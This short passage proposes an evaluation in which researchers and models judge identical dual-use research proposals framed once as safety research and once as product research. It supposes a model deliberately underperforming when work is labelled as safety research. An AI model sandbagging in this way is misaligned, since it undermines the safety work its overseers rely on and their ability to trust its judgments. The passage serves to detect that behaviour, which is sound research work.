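Evaluators could start with an easier check modelled on OpenAI's. They could take pairs of proposals for work that could serve either safety or an ordinary product, such as a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning. Researchers and models would judge each pair twice, once described as safety research and once as product research, with identical methods and experiments. If a model lost more accuracy than people did under the safety description, the description itself would be the likely cause.
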